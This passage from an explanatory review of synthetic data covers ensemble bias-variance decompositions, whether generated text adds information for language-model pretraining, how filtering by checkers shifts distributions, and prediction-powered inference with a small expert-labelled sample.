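The type of analysis doesn't reliably predict whether synthetic data will reproduce a result, either. The draft lottery and quarter-of-birth studies both depend on when in the year a person was born. The synthetic file reproduced the lottery result almost exactly but not the quarter-of-birth result, even though the lottery result seemed less likely to survive synthesis. The lottery study also follows people over time, which usually worked badly in this file, and its effect lasted only for men born within a few years of each other.

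An inaccurate coefficient does little harm when synthetic data is used for teaching or writing code, so no check is necessary. Using the data to choose which questions to pursue is riskier, because analyses of the SIPP file missed real relationships much more often than they found false ones. A significant result in such a file is a good reason to request validation, but a question may still be worth pursuing if the result is not significant.

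## What changes when the analysis is the training of a model?

Users of agency data want to estimate a population quantity and know how far off the estimate might be. Someone who trains a model on generated data wants it to predict new real cases accurately, and usually reports no standard error. Abdel-Azim and colleagues treat these as two kinds of target, a number that describes the population and a rule for predicting individual cases. The same errors in the data affect both, but in very different proportions.

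Here the generator makes the data, and the predictor is the model that someone trains on them.

| Source of error | Estimating a mean | Training a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The real sample differs from the population | x̄ misses μ | The generator learns accidents of the n real records |
| Fitting the generator involves chance | The agency draws the parameters at random | Each training run ends with different weights |
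| The generator produces only k records | ȳ misses the generator's mean | The predictor learns accidents of those k records |
| The analysis involves chance | No counterpart, since a mean is a fixed formula | Starting weights and the order of the data affect the result |
| The generator is wrong | The estimate is biased | Predictions are wrong in the same direction every time |

### The parts of a prediction error

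Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, worked out how much each source contributes. In their setting, a developer fits m generators independently to the same real data, draws one dataset from each, trains a predictor on each dataset, and averages the m predictions. For a new case, the expected squared error is

MV/m + SDV/m + RDV + (SDB + MB)² + noise

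The table explains the terms and gives their values in a simple example. The generator is the earlier bell curve, with n = k = 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Its centre is drawn at random, as in Rubin's scheme. For every new case, the predictor gives the mean of the synthetic records it was trained on.

| Term | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model variance (MV) | How much predictions change when the same generator draws new records, or when training involves chance | σ²/k = 1 |
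| Synthetic data variance (SDV) | How much they change between generators fitted to the same real data | σ²/n = 1 |
| Real data variance (RDV) | How much they would change with a new real sample | σ²/n = 1 |
| Synthetic data bias (SDB) | How far the generator's relationships are from the real ones, on average | 0 |
| Model bias (MB) | How far the predictor is from the generator's relationships, on average | 0 |
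| Noise | How much real cases vary around the best possible prediction | σ² = 100 |

Only the first two terms shrink as m grows. The total error is 101 + 2/m, which is 103 with one dataset and approaches 101 with many. Subtracting the noise leaves 3 and 1, the variances of the estimated mean. Using a very large number of datasets instead of one therefore reduces the statistician's variance by two-thirds but the developer's prediction error by only about 2%.

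Averaging over many datasets helps much more when the predictor is unstable. A nearest-neighbour predictor, for example, copies the outcome of the most similar record in its training data. Each prediction contains that record's full random error, so MV is about 100 instead of 1. The total error is about 200 with one dataset, and averaging over many can nearly halve it.

Generating several datasets has a different effect from generating one larger dataset. In the example of the mean, increasing the number of datasets, m, reduces both MV and SDV, while increasing the size of each dataset, k, reduces only MV.

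Because both terms shrink in proportion to 1/m, m datasets give a fraction 1 − 1/m of the greatest possible benefit. Two datasets give half of it, ten give 90% and a hundred give 99%. A developer can estimate the greatest possible benefit by measuring the improvement from one dataset to two and doubling it.

The formula also matters for choosing a generator. If a generator returned an exact copy of the real data, MV and SDV would be zero and extra datasets would not help. RDV and SDV would be zero for a generator that drew from the true population, and averaging over its datasets could beat training on the real sample, though such a generator would need information from outside that sample. The exact copy would nevertheless get a perfect score on any measure that compares the synthetic file with the real file, such as the pMSE. Räisä and Honkela therefore recommend measures that compare the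 generator's distribution with the real distribution, such as how well predictors trained on its data perform on real cases.

### Tests on seven datasets

Räisä and Honkela tested their theory on seven public datasets, ranging in size from 569 breast tumour records to 50,000 records of Californians from the American Community Survey. They set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing and used the rest to make 32 synthetic datasets with Synthpop and 32 with a diffusion model. They repeated this with three different splits of the data. The table gives the mean squared error with Synthpop for predicting the logarithm of a person's income and the number of rings on an abalone, a kind of shellfish.

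| Predictor | Income, m = 1 | Income, m = 2 | Income, m = 32 | Abalone, m = 1 | Abalone, m = 2 | Abalone, m = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 9.37 | 7.38 | 4.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.38 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 9.52 | 7.35 | 5.13 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 6.02 | 5.38 | 4.81 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 5.45 | 5.25 | 4.96 |
| Ridge regression | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 5.57 | 5.43 | 5.33 |

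With 32 datasets, the error of the decision trees fell by 45% on the income data and 47% on the abalone data. The error of ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, fell by about 1% and 4%. The nearest-neighbour error on the income data fell by nearly half, in line with the rough calculation above.

These trees were an extreme case because they split until they fitted their training data exactly. Gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, had an error of 0.68 on income when trained on a single dataset. Choosing a more stable predictor therefore helped about as much as generating 31 more datasets. On abalones, the averaged trees did better than gradient boosting trained on one dataset.

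Even a simple predictor can be unstable when it is trained on little data. On a table of 1,000 German bank customers, the Brier score of logistic regression (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities) fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

The rule for predicting the benefit also worked fairly well. From the results for one and two datasets, it predicted an error of 0.70 for the income trees at m = 32, and the actual error was 0.69. The rule is less reliable when the errors used to make the prediction are noisy. On a table of 1,338 insurance customers, the nearest-neighbour error with one dataset varied considerably between splits. The average error was 0.29 with one dataset and 0.20 with two, which gives a prediction of about 0.12 at m = 32, but the actual error was 0.14.

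With 32 datasets from the diffusion model, the error on income was 0.82 for decision trees and 0.87 for ridge regression, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for Synthpop. Averaging over 32 datasets removes most of MV and SDV but not bias, so bias in the diffusion model is the most likely reason for the gap. On the abalone table and a table of California house prices, six of the nine predictors had exactly the same error with one dataset from the diffusion model as with two, as if it had produced the same file twice.

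If all the datasets come from one noisy summary, differential privacy adds another variance term to the formula, which averaging cannot reduce. The alternative is to split the privacy budget between m runs, which makes each dataset noisier. Räisä and Honkela were somewhat surprised to find that this could still help. With a total ε of 1.5, using 32 datasets reduced the nearest-neighbour Brier score from 0.23 to 0.12, but the gradient boosting score rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12.

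The formula applies to squared error and the Brier score, but language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct next piece of text a low probability. For cross-entropy, Räisä and Honkela could prove only an upper bound that does not depend on m. More datasets generally reduced cross-entropy in their tests, but those tests used small tables and no language models.

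### Ensembles of deep generators

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, had already proposed averaging predictors over synthetic datasets for deep generators. They trained CTGAN 20 times on the same real data, with different random starting weights, and drew one dataset from each generator. They trained classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real records. The table gives the average AUC over six datasets. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

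| Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Real data | 0.927 |
| One synthetic dataset, one classifier | 0.889 |
| One synthetic dataset, 20 classifiers averaged | 0.897 |
| 20 synthetic datasets pooled, one classifier | 0.912 |
| 5 synthetic datasets, one classifier each | 0.920 |
| 20 synthetic datasets, one classifier each | 0.929 |

Averaging 20 classifiers trained on the same dataset, which removes much of the randomness in training, raised the AUC by 0.008. Using 20 datasets raised it by 0.040, so differences between the datasets mattered much more. Pooling the datasets gave more than half of this gain with only one classifier to run. The final score is slightly above the real-data score, but that may come from averaging 20 classifiers, because the real-data score seems to come from a single one.

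Van Breugel and colleagues advise publishers to keep the datasets in separate files or to label each record with the dataset it belongs to. If a publisher mixes the records without labels, users can't see how much the generators' output differs.

*Beyond a Single Mode* (Tronchin, Löfstedt and colleagues, 2025) later tested pooling with medical images. The researchers trained 22 kinds of generative adversarial network on each of three sets of scans and saved each network at five points during training, which gave 110 generators per set. Using all 110 would have taken more computation and included poor generators, so they searched for a small group whose images were close to the real ones but overlapped little with each other. They report that the selected groups made the synthetic images more useful for training diagnostic models. Because they combined the images into one training set, the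 study supports using varied generators but doesn't test averaging predictions.

### What several datasets can't reveal

Räisä and Honkela's formula assumes that the developer fits each generator independently. If the datasets are related, the formula gains a covariance term (COV), which measures how far their errors move together:

MV/m + SDV/m + (1 − 1/m)COV + RDV + (SDB + MB)² + noise

When all m datasets come from one trained generator, they share any error it acquired in training, and COV equals SDV. The second and third terms then add up to SDV, however large m is. A developer who samples repeatedly from one language model is in this position. The differences between the samples show how much sampling noise there is, but not how much the text would change if the model were retrained, or whether the text is biased.

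Training several generators reveals more than training one, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the error that comes from the real sample. A bell-curve generator centred on the sample mean x̄ has the same centre every time a developer refits it to the same records, so refitting doesn't reveal the error in x̄. Neural networks differ between runs because their starting weights are random, but these differences aren't guaranteed to be as large as the sampling error. Van Breugel and colleagues call their ensemble a crude approximation to drawing parameters from a posterior distribution.

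Fitting each generator to a different random resample of the real records would make the sampling error visible. Van Breugel and colleagues instead gave every generator the same records because that had worked well for ordinary prediction models. Even with resampling, the generators could all share a bias. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests neural networks for engineering simulations, similarly warns that if the networks in an ensemble reach similar solutions, their predictions will be close together even when all of them are wrong.

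The comparison with the agencies' methods fails for large language models because of the computation required. An agency can draw new parameters for a regression with very little computation. An ensemble of five deep generators requires five training runs, then five more for the predictors, and each new prediction requires running all five predictors. That is manageable for tabular data, but training a large language model five times just to measure how much the results vary would be prohibitively expensive.

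Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several generators from one training run. Tronchin and colleagues saved a network at different points during training. Van Breugel and colleagues also suggest sharing most of the weights between generators, or switching off random parts of a single network each time it generates data.

Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger (2026), in *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis*, tried another method with CTGAN. They recorded the network's changing weights during the later part of training and used the average and spread of those weights to define a bell curve. Each new set of weights drawn from this curve acts as a slightly different generator. The method needs about three times the storage of one generator, however many sets the developer draws, and adds little training time. Nasution and colleagues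 report that the resulting data preserved statistical results better and carried less privacy risk than data from ordinary CTGAN.

However, all the draws come from around one trained solution, so they may agree more than independently trained generators would. The method also switches to new weights for each batch of records and puts all the batches in one file, so a developer would have to keep the batches separate to measure disagreement between generators.

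Developers of language models can also generate text with several existing models. This avoids the cost of training new ones, but models trained on much the same web pages may make the same mistakes.

### Testing each use separately

Congeniality matters in training too, because a generated dataset can help a model with one task and harm it on another. In the earlier example of a course that raises income, the generator gave both groups an effect of 2 instead of 3 and 1. A predictor trained on those data would be off by about 0.5 for each person, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. Incomes had a standard deviation of 5 around their predicted values, so the squared error would be 25 even without this mistake, and the mistake raises it by only 1%. A developer who tested only income predictions would probably not notice. But anyone who used the model to decide which group should take the course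 would see no difference in how much each group benefits.

Van Breugel and colleagues found a similar problem in Mexican Covid-19 records. Classifiers trained on one synthetic dataset performed about as well overall as those trained on real data, but did worse for most underrepresented groups. The ensemble did better for these groups than classifiers trained on real data, which van Breugel and colleagues attribute to a stabilising effect of the extra synthetic data.

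Kulynych and colleagues treat model training as one of the analyses for which synthetic data may or may not be valid. Their example is a fraud detection model that relies on known patterns in transactions. The data holder can design the generator to reproduce those patterns, but has no list of the patterns that matter for a general-purpose language model. Abdel-Azim and colleagues make a similar distinction between stages of language model training. They consider synthetic data fairly well established in the later stages, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, where developers have specific objectives and little real data. They consider its effects poorly understood in pretraining, when a model learns from a broad collection of text.

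Testing a model on synthetic data is a poor substitute for testing it on real data. Van Breugel and colleagues trained predictors on part of a synthetic dataset and tested them on the rest. The average score over five tasks was 0.84, while the same predictors scored 0.74 on real data. On one artificial task, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. The generator's mistakes appeared in both the training and the test records, so reproducing them raised the predictors' scores. When the test records came from other generators, the average score was 0.72, which is slightly below the real-data score but much closer to it.

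This kind of testing can also favour the wrong type of predictor. Van Breugel and colleagues compared seven types on prostate cancer records. When tested on real data, logistic regression did best and a deep neural network did worst. On data from the same generator, logistic regression fell to fourth place and the neural network rose to fifth. The researchers partly blame congeniality, because the generator, CTGAN, is itself a neural network and a similar predictor can more easily copy its mistakes. Testing on data from other generators restored the correct order.

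Developers have an advantage over most users of agency data because they can often test on real cases. These tests measure total error, including bias that no combining rule can detect, but only for the kinds of cases they contain. They also have sampling error. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A developer who wants to know whether generated data made a model better at mathematics but worse at translation therefore needs enough real cases of each.

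## Can generated data teach a model anything the real data did not contain?

If a developer fits a generator to real records and uses no other source, the generated records can't contain more information about the population than the real records and the generator's assumptions provide. Generated data can still improve a model if outside information enters during generation or selection, or if the model has not yet learned everything it could from the real records.

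### The pessimistic argument

Anyone who holds the real records can fit the generator and draw synthetic records from it, using only a computer and a source of random numbers. The synthetic file therefore can't tell them anything about the population that they couldn't have worked out without it. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

I(population; synthetic data) ≤ I(population; real data)

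Here I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The inequality holds whether the generator is a bell curve or a huge neural network, as long as it has learned only from the real data.

A generator that makes a correct assumption can add information the real data did not contain. If income rises in a straight line with schooling, a generator that assumes so can produce sensible incomes for a level of schooling that nobody in the sample has. But the analyst could have fitted the same line to the real data.

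Kulynych and colleagues apply this reasoning to augmentation, which means adding synthetic records to real ones. Suppose a hospital has few patients over 80 and wants a diagnostic model that works for them. A generator trained on the hospital's own records can produce thousands more such patients, but they will all be variations on the few in those records. SMOTE, an older method that Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe as a standard baseline, creates such variations explicitly by interpolating between similar cases in a rare group. From patients aged 82 and 86 with blood pressures of 150 and 160, it might create one aged 84 with a blood pressure of 155. SMOTE adds only the assumption that people whose values fall between those of two real patients resemble both.

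That assumption can make a predictor more stable. Kulynych and colleagues accept that augmentation from the developer's own data may help in this way, but they cite two studies in which it did no better, or at most modestly better, than SMOTE or repeating the rare cases. They think claims that augmentation makes datasets more representative are probably overstated.

A few hundred real cases from the population the model will serve may be enough to test whether augmentation helped, even when training would need thousands. If the developer has none, perhaps because they augmented the data to make up for a lack of such cases, nobody can tell whether augmentation made the model better or worse.

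Augmenting data to make an estimate more precise is harder to defend, because the analyst does not know the true value and so cannot check the estimate against it. Kulynych and colleagues discuss a proposal by El Kababji and colleagues to add synthetic patients to clinical trials that recruit too few real ones. A generator trained on the enrolled patients produces the synthetic ones, and the analyst estimates the treatment effect from both groups. El Kababji and colleagues tested the idea through replication studies, but researchers whose trial has recruited too few patients have no known result to replicate. If they analyse the synthetic patients as if they were real, the confidence interval shrinks even though no new patient has taken the treatment.

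### How outside information gets in

The inequality doesn't apply when the generator has learned from other data. In one of Kulynych and colleagues' case studies, Ktena and colleagues trained image generators on outside collections of medical images, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the diagnostic model would be used. They then used the generators to create images of conditions and patient groups that were rare in the labelled training data. The resulting classifiers were more consistent across groups and worked better at new sites. The unlabelled images contained information about those sites that the labelled data lacked.

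People can add information to generated data by choosing or correcting examples. Web captions are often short or barely related to the image, so Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model on carefully selected, detailed descriptions and used it to recaption the training images for models that generate pictures from text. Models trained on the new captions followed written instructions more closely. People's choices about what makes a good description reached these models through the captions.

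An automatic checker can also add information by showing which of a model's outputs are right. A developer can ask a model for many programs to solve a problem, run each on a set of tests, and train on those that pass. For mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won each game. It used no human games.

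Known symmetries work in a similar way. A tissue sample under a microscope has no top or bottom, so a developer can rotate each labelled image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and get four training examples from one. The rotated copies add the information that the diagnosis doesn't depend on orientation. If orientation does matter, some of the new labels will be wrong. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but the rotated copy would still be labelled 6.

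Statistical agencies usually had none of these sources. They fitted the generator to one confidential file and checked the output against the same file, because they wanted to reproduce its relationships. Outside information could have made the synthetic results differ from the real ones. Rubin's original scheme did add some outside information through its population list.

### Learning more from the same data

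The data processing inequality also doesn't account for how much work it takes to use the information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical theory is misleading about synthetic data because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a calculation can turn information that was present but out of reach into patterns the learner can learn. The paper uses AlphaZero as an example. The rules and the training procedure are both short, but the trained network is large and plays very well.

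Rewriting text may help for the same reason. A sentence that names a method and then its country of origin trains a language model to predict the country from the method. Rewriting it as a question that starts from the country also trains the model to predict the method from the country. Both versions contain the same fact, but a model may learn it more reliably from both than from one alone.

Most users of agency data had little to gain from this, because the standard formulas for estimating a mean or fitting a regression already use the relevant information in the file efficiently. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to use the information in its data as efficiently.

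The cleanest tests use a generator trained only on the same real text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, paired related documents in a collection of web text, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, then used it to produce new documents from the whole collection. Ordinary training treats documents separately, so it misses much of what connects them.

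In the larger experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which only 50 billion were unique real tokens. Adding the generated documents worked better than repeating the real text 20 times, and it closed a significant part of the gap to a model with access to 20 times as much unique real text. No stronger model wrote the documents, so the gain is good evidence that ordinary training had left useful information unlearned.

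*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), shows that rewriting real documents can improve a model, but can take far more generated text than real text for the same gain. They had 200 million tokens of real web text in 164,000 documents, and used another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to rewrite each document up to 32 times. The models they trained had 300 million parameters. The loss on new web text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then levelled off. By their estimate, a model trained only on real text would have needed 1.48 times as much of it to do as well, or about 96 million more tokens. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, at the average lengths they report.

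Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80. When joining the rewrites, putting the original last worked best. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because predicting a detailed original from looser versions is a harder and more instructive task than the reverse.

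They also tried self-distillation, in which a model trains on text from an earlier model with the same design and the same real data. This improved a single model, but the benefit disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many models. As they averaged more models, the loss approached 3.32 with self-distillation and 3.31 without it. Rewriting lowered that limit by at least 0.12. Self-distillation therefore seems to have given a single model some of the benefit of averaging, while rewriting added a benefit that averaging did not provide.

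### Did the gain come from the rewriter?

Llama had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so its rewrites may have contained outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think this doesn't fully explain why rewriting helped. One is that rewriting helped more when they made the student model five times larger, even though the student was then closer in ability to the rewriter. But a larger student may also be better at learning any outside knowledge in the rewrites, which weakens this reason. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which Llama improved at recalling facts by training on its own rewrites.

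Generator size provides better evidence, because larger generators should produce better training data if outside knowledge is the main benefit. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter model were better than those from a 3-billion-parameter model, but that a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generators from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The student model's average benchmark score rose from 13.8 with the smallest generator to 15.3 with the 1-billion-parameter one, then fell to 14.8 with the largest. The best generator in their comparison of model families was SmolLM2, which had been trained specifically on rewriting tasks. Skill at rewriting seems to matter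 more than knowledge once a generator is reasonably capable.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained student models on about a tenth of the text that standard estimates recommend for their size. A small generator rewrote the text or turned it into questions, comparisons and explanations. They rewarded the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and covering material the student hadn't yet learned. Compared with repeating the real text, using the generated text was like having 3.4 to 5.2 times as much real text.

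Yu and Xiong's claim that the method introduces no external information is doubtful, because the generator started as a model already trained on other text, a second model judged its faithfulness, and a separate collection of tasks helped determine which outputs earned a reward. The scores also suggest that outside information helped. With 2.2 billion real tokens, the 1.1-billion-parameter student averaged 55.8% on nine benchmarks, slightly more than the 55.6% of a model trained on 56.8 billion tokens of unique real text. The student did better on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions (45.9% against 40.6%), and worse on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage (49.2% against 52.6%). Practice with questions and answers could explain part of that pattern, and the developers chose that format rather than taking it from the web pages.

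### At what share do the gains stop?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web pages with either rewritten pages or newly written textbooks, and measured loss on held-out text of many kinds. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds real text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on real text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster than those trained on real text, and models trained only on textbooks did notably worse.

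Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of generated data from 10% to 90%, keeping the total at 21 billion tokens, and scored the models on 12 benchmarks. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) looked for the best share of generated data when the generator had learned only from the same collection as the student.

| Study | Generated text | Best share found | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rewritten web pages | About 30% | Loss |
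| Kang and colleagues | Textbooks | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones | Loss |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Tables, tutorials, questions and maths problems | 60% to 80% | Benchmarks |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | New documents, no outside generator | 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 25% for a 6-billion one | Mainly benchmarks |
| Kim and colleagues | Many rewrites of very little real text | 75% to 90% | Loss |

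The best share of generated data depends partly on what else the developer could train on. Kim and colleagues had so little real text that their alternative was to repeat it many more times, while Kang and colleagues could add fresh web pages. Kang and colleagues' figure of 30% is approximate. Their main runs included 33%, but their detailed search tested 20% and 50% and nothing in between.

The choice of measure also matters. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, the score was 11.8 with only the real text from the mixture, 15.1 with 10% generated text, and 16.8 at the peak. The first 10% of generated text brought two-thirds of the improvement, as one would expect if the student models mainly needed some exposure to the format of the tests. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing a match in format with better data. Compared with a strong set of real web pages, text rewritten as tables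 raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the HellaSwag score from 9.3 to 7.7.

In one set of runs in *Continually self-improving AI*, most question-answering scores peaked at 75 billion generated tokens, while predictions of ordinary text kept improving. A developer's choice of how large a share of generated data to use would therefore have depended on which measure they used.

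Real text remained useful throughout. With one generator, Niklaus and colleagues' student models scored 12.3 when trained on tutorials alone and 14.3 when real text made up half the mixture. For maths problems, the difference was only 0.1. All these experiments cover a single round of training, so they don't show what happens when each new model learns from the previous one's output.

### What selection costs

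A checker or a person who selects generated records also changes their distribution. If the generator produces record x with probability g(x), and the checker accepts it with probability a(x), then

probability of x among the kept records ∝ g(x) × a(x)

Suppose a model tries 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones.

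| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct solutions kept | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong solutions kept | 5 | 45 |
| Share of kept solutions that are wrong | 0.6% | 31% |

Half the problems were hard, but only 14% of the kept solutions are for hard problems, so nobody could use the kept file to estimate how difficult the original problems were or how often the model solves them. For training, the developer can restore the balance by making ten times as many attempts at the hard problems. But the checker is least reliable as a filter on those problems, where the model most needs help. It would keep about 1,000 correct solutions and 450 wrong ones, so 31% would still be wrong.

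The checker can't detect the wrong solutions that remain, so a model trained on them may learn to make the same mistakes. A test suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of. A proof assistant is far stricter, but it checks the formal statement it receives, which may not express the problem someone meant to solve.

An imperfect checker can nevertheless improve an estimate. Take Reiter's population again, with a true mean of 0, a standard deviation of 10 and a sample of 100 whose mean is 0.8. The generator draws a very large number of records from a bell curve centred on 0.8. Suppose the checker thinks the centre is c and accepts a record x with probability

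a(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / 200)

The kept records then follow a bell curve centred halfway between the two, at (0.8 + c)/2. If c is 0.2, their mean is 0.5, which is closer to the truth. Over repeated samples, the kept mean varies half as much as the sample mean, with a standard error of 0.5 instead of 1, but it has a bias of c/2. Its average squared error is

0.25 + c²/4

This is less than the original 1 whenever the checker is wrong by less than about 1.7. If the checker is wrong by 3, the filtered data are worse than the unfiltered data.

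Filtering also reduced the standard deviation from 10 to 7.1. With c = 0.2, about 9% of the kept records are above 10, compared with 16% of the population. The filtered file is therefore better for estimating the mean but worse for estimating how many people have high values.

If the developer refits the generator to the kept records and filters again, the mean moves from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.35, and eventually to the checker's 0.2. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) develops a theory of this process, in which filtering helps at first by reducing variance, but in the long run the estimate converges to the value built into the checker. Repeated filtering therefore adds reliable knowledge if the checker is good but moves the model away from the truth if the checker is biased.

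Yu and Xiong's results show how much the choice of checker matters. For the 400-million-parameter student, rewriting closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated real text and training on unique real text, but only 39% without the reward for faithfulness. When the reward covered quality but not faithfulness, the rewrites drifted further from their sources than the untrained generator's did.

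The faithfulness reward had its own weakness. For text turned into questions and other formats, the judge that supplied the reward rated 96% of the trained generator's outputs as faithful, compared with 35% before training. But the generator had been trained to score well with that judge, which had learned from another model's labels. Yu and Xiong also ran an independent check, in which the share of outputs that kept at least 80% of the names in the source rose from 62% to 76%. The two checks measure different things, but the smaller improvement is a reason to be cautious about the judge's figure.

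Correctness may also be the wrong thing to select for. Niklaus and colleagues asked several generators to turn web pages into maths problems. 79% of Qwen 3's equations were right, compared with 57% of SmolLM2's, and nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's outputs contained no numbers. Yet across all four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.6 on average, while those trained on Qwen's scored 14.5. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to variety, since Qwen began its 10,000 maths problems in only 40 different ways and SmolLM2 in almost 1,900. However, most of the advantage came from reading tests, and the two groups of models scored almost the same in maths, so a developer who wants a model to be better at maths might still prefer to filter for correct arithmetic.

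### Name the source of the added information

Before training on generated data, a developer should be able to say what information the data add and where that information came from. The developer can then design an experiment that could prove each answer wrong.

| Claimed source | Comparison to run |
|---|---|
| A generator trained on other data | Use a generator trained only on the developer's own data |
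| A checker | Train on the same number of unfiltered outputs, and inspect a sample of accepted ones by hand |
| Human selection | Train on outputs chosen at random |
| A known symmetry | Test whether the label stays correct on real transformed cases |
| No new information, but easier learning | Repeat the real data for the same amount of training |

The developer should judge each comparison on real cases from the intended use, including some in a different format from the generated data. Data generated only from the original records and the generator's assumptions can still improve training, but it adds no new evidence about the population. Synthetic patients in an undersized trial, for example, provide no new evidence about the treatment, because everything they seem to add came from the patients already enrolled.

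## How can a small real sample correct conclusions drawn from generated data?

Researchers sometimes have plenty of real cases but lack only the outcomes, for example because an expert has to assess each one. A model can then predict the missing outcomes, and a small sample of expert assessments shows how wrong the predictions tend to be.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot answers users' questions correctly. The chatbot has answered 10,000 real questions, and another model, the judge, marks 60% of the answers as correct. Experts then mark the answers to 200 more questions, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge marks these too. The judge and the experts agree on 180 answers, but the judge marks the other 20 as correct and the experts mark them as wrong. The judge's score is about 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

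### The estimator and its error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its name. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to case x, and y the real label. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the estimate of a mean is

(1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first term averages the model's labels over the unlabelled cases. The second is the average error on the labelled cases. If the model's labels are too high on average, the first term is too high and the second is too low by the same amount, so the bias cancels. The two terms come from separate cases, so their variances add:

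Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

In the example, half the answers are correct, so y has a variance of 0.25. The error y − f is −1 for a tenth of the answers and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The judge's marks have a variance of 0.24.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 marks alone | 0.005 | 59% to 61% |
| Experts' 200 marks alone | 0.035 | 43% to 57% |
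| Both, combined | 0.022 | 46% to 54% |

The judge's marks alone give a narrow interval around the wrong value. Without the judge, the experts would have had to mark about 530 answers to match the precision of the combined estimate.

Having the judge mark a million answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.021, because the second term depends on the 200 expert marks. The bell-curve generator had a similar limit, but here the combined estimate is more precise than one from the expert marks alone. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the 10,000 questions are real and the judge learned to mark answers from other data.

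As Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. They mostly used it for means and totals, with a few variables they understood well. Prediction-powered inference can use labels from any model and also works for medians and regression coefficients.

### Which cases the experts must label

The labelled cases must be drawn at random from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If all the judge's mistakes were on hard questions and the experts marked only easy ones, the experts would find no errors, and the corrected estimate would stay at 60%.

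The developer can choose some cases for labeling more often than others, such as answers on which the judge was unsure, but must know the probability of choosing each one and weight the results accordingly. Such weighting does not help if the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown outcome itself. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that every method it tested is then biased, including using the real labels alone.

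The model that supplies the labels must also not have learned from the cases the experts labelled. If the developer adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 200 answers, the judge will make fewer mistakes on them than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues showed this using house prices predicted from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train the predictor and to correct it, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

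Sometimes the only labels available for training are the ones needed for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labelled cases into parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and measure its errors on the one left out. They found that this consistently gave more statistical power than setting some labels aside for training alone.

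### When the generated labels are poor

The basic estimator stays unbiased with a bad judge, but it can be less precise than the expert labels alone. If the judge flips a coin for each answer, subtracting its mark from the expert's only adds noise. Song and colleagues give the condition for the case where labelled examples are a small share of the total. The basic estimator does worse than the real labels alone when

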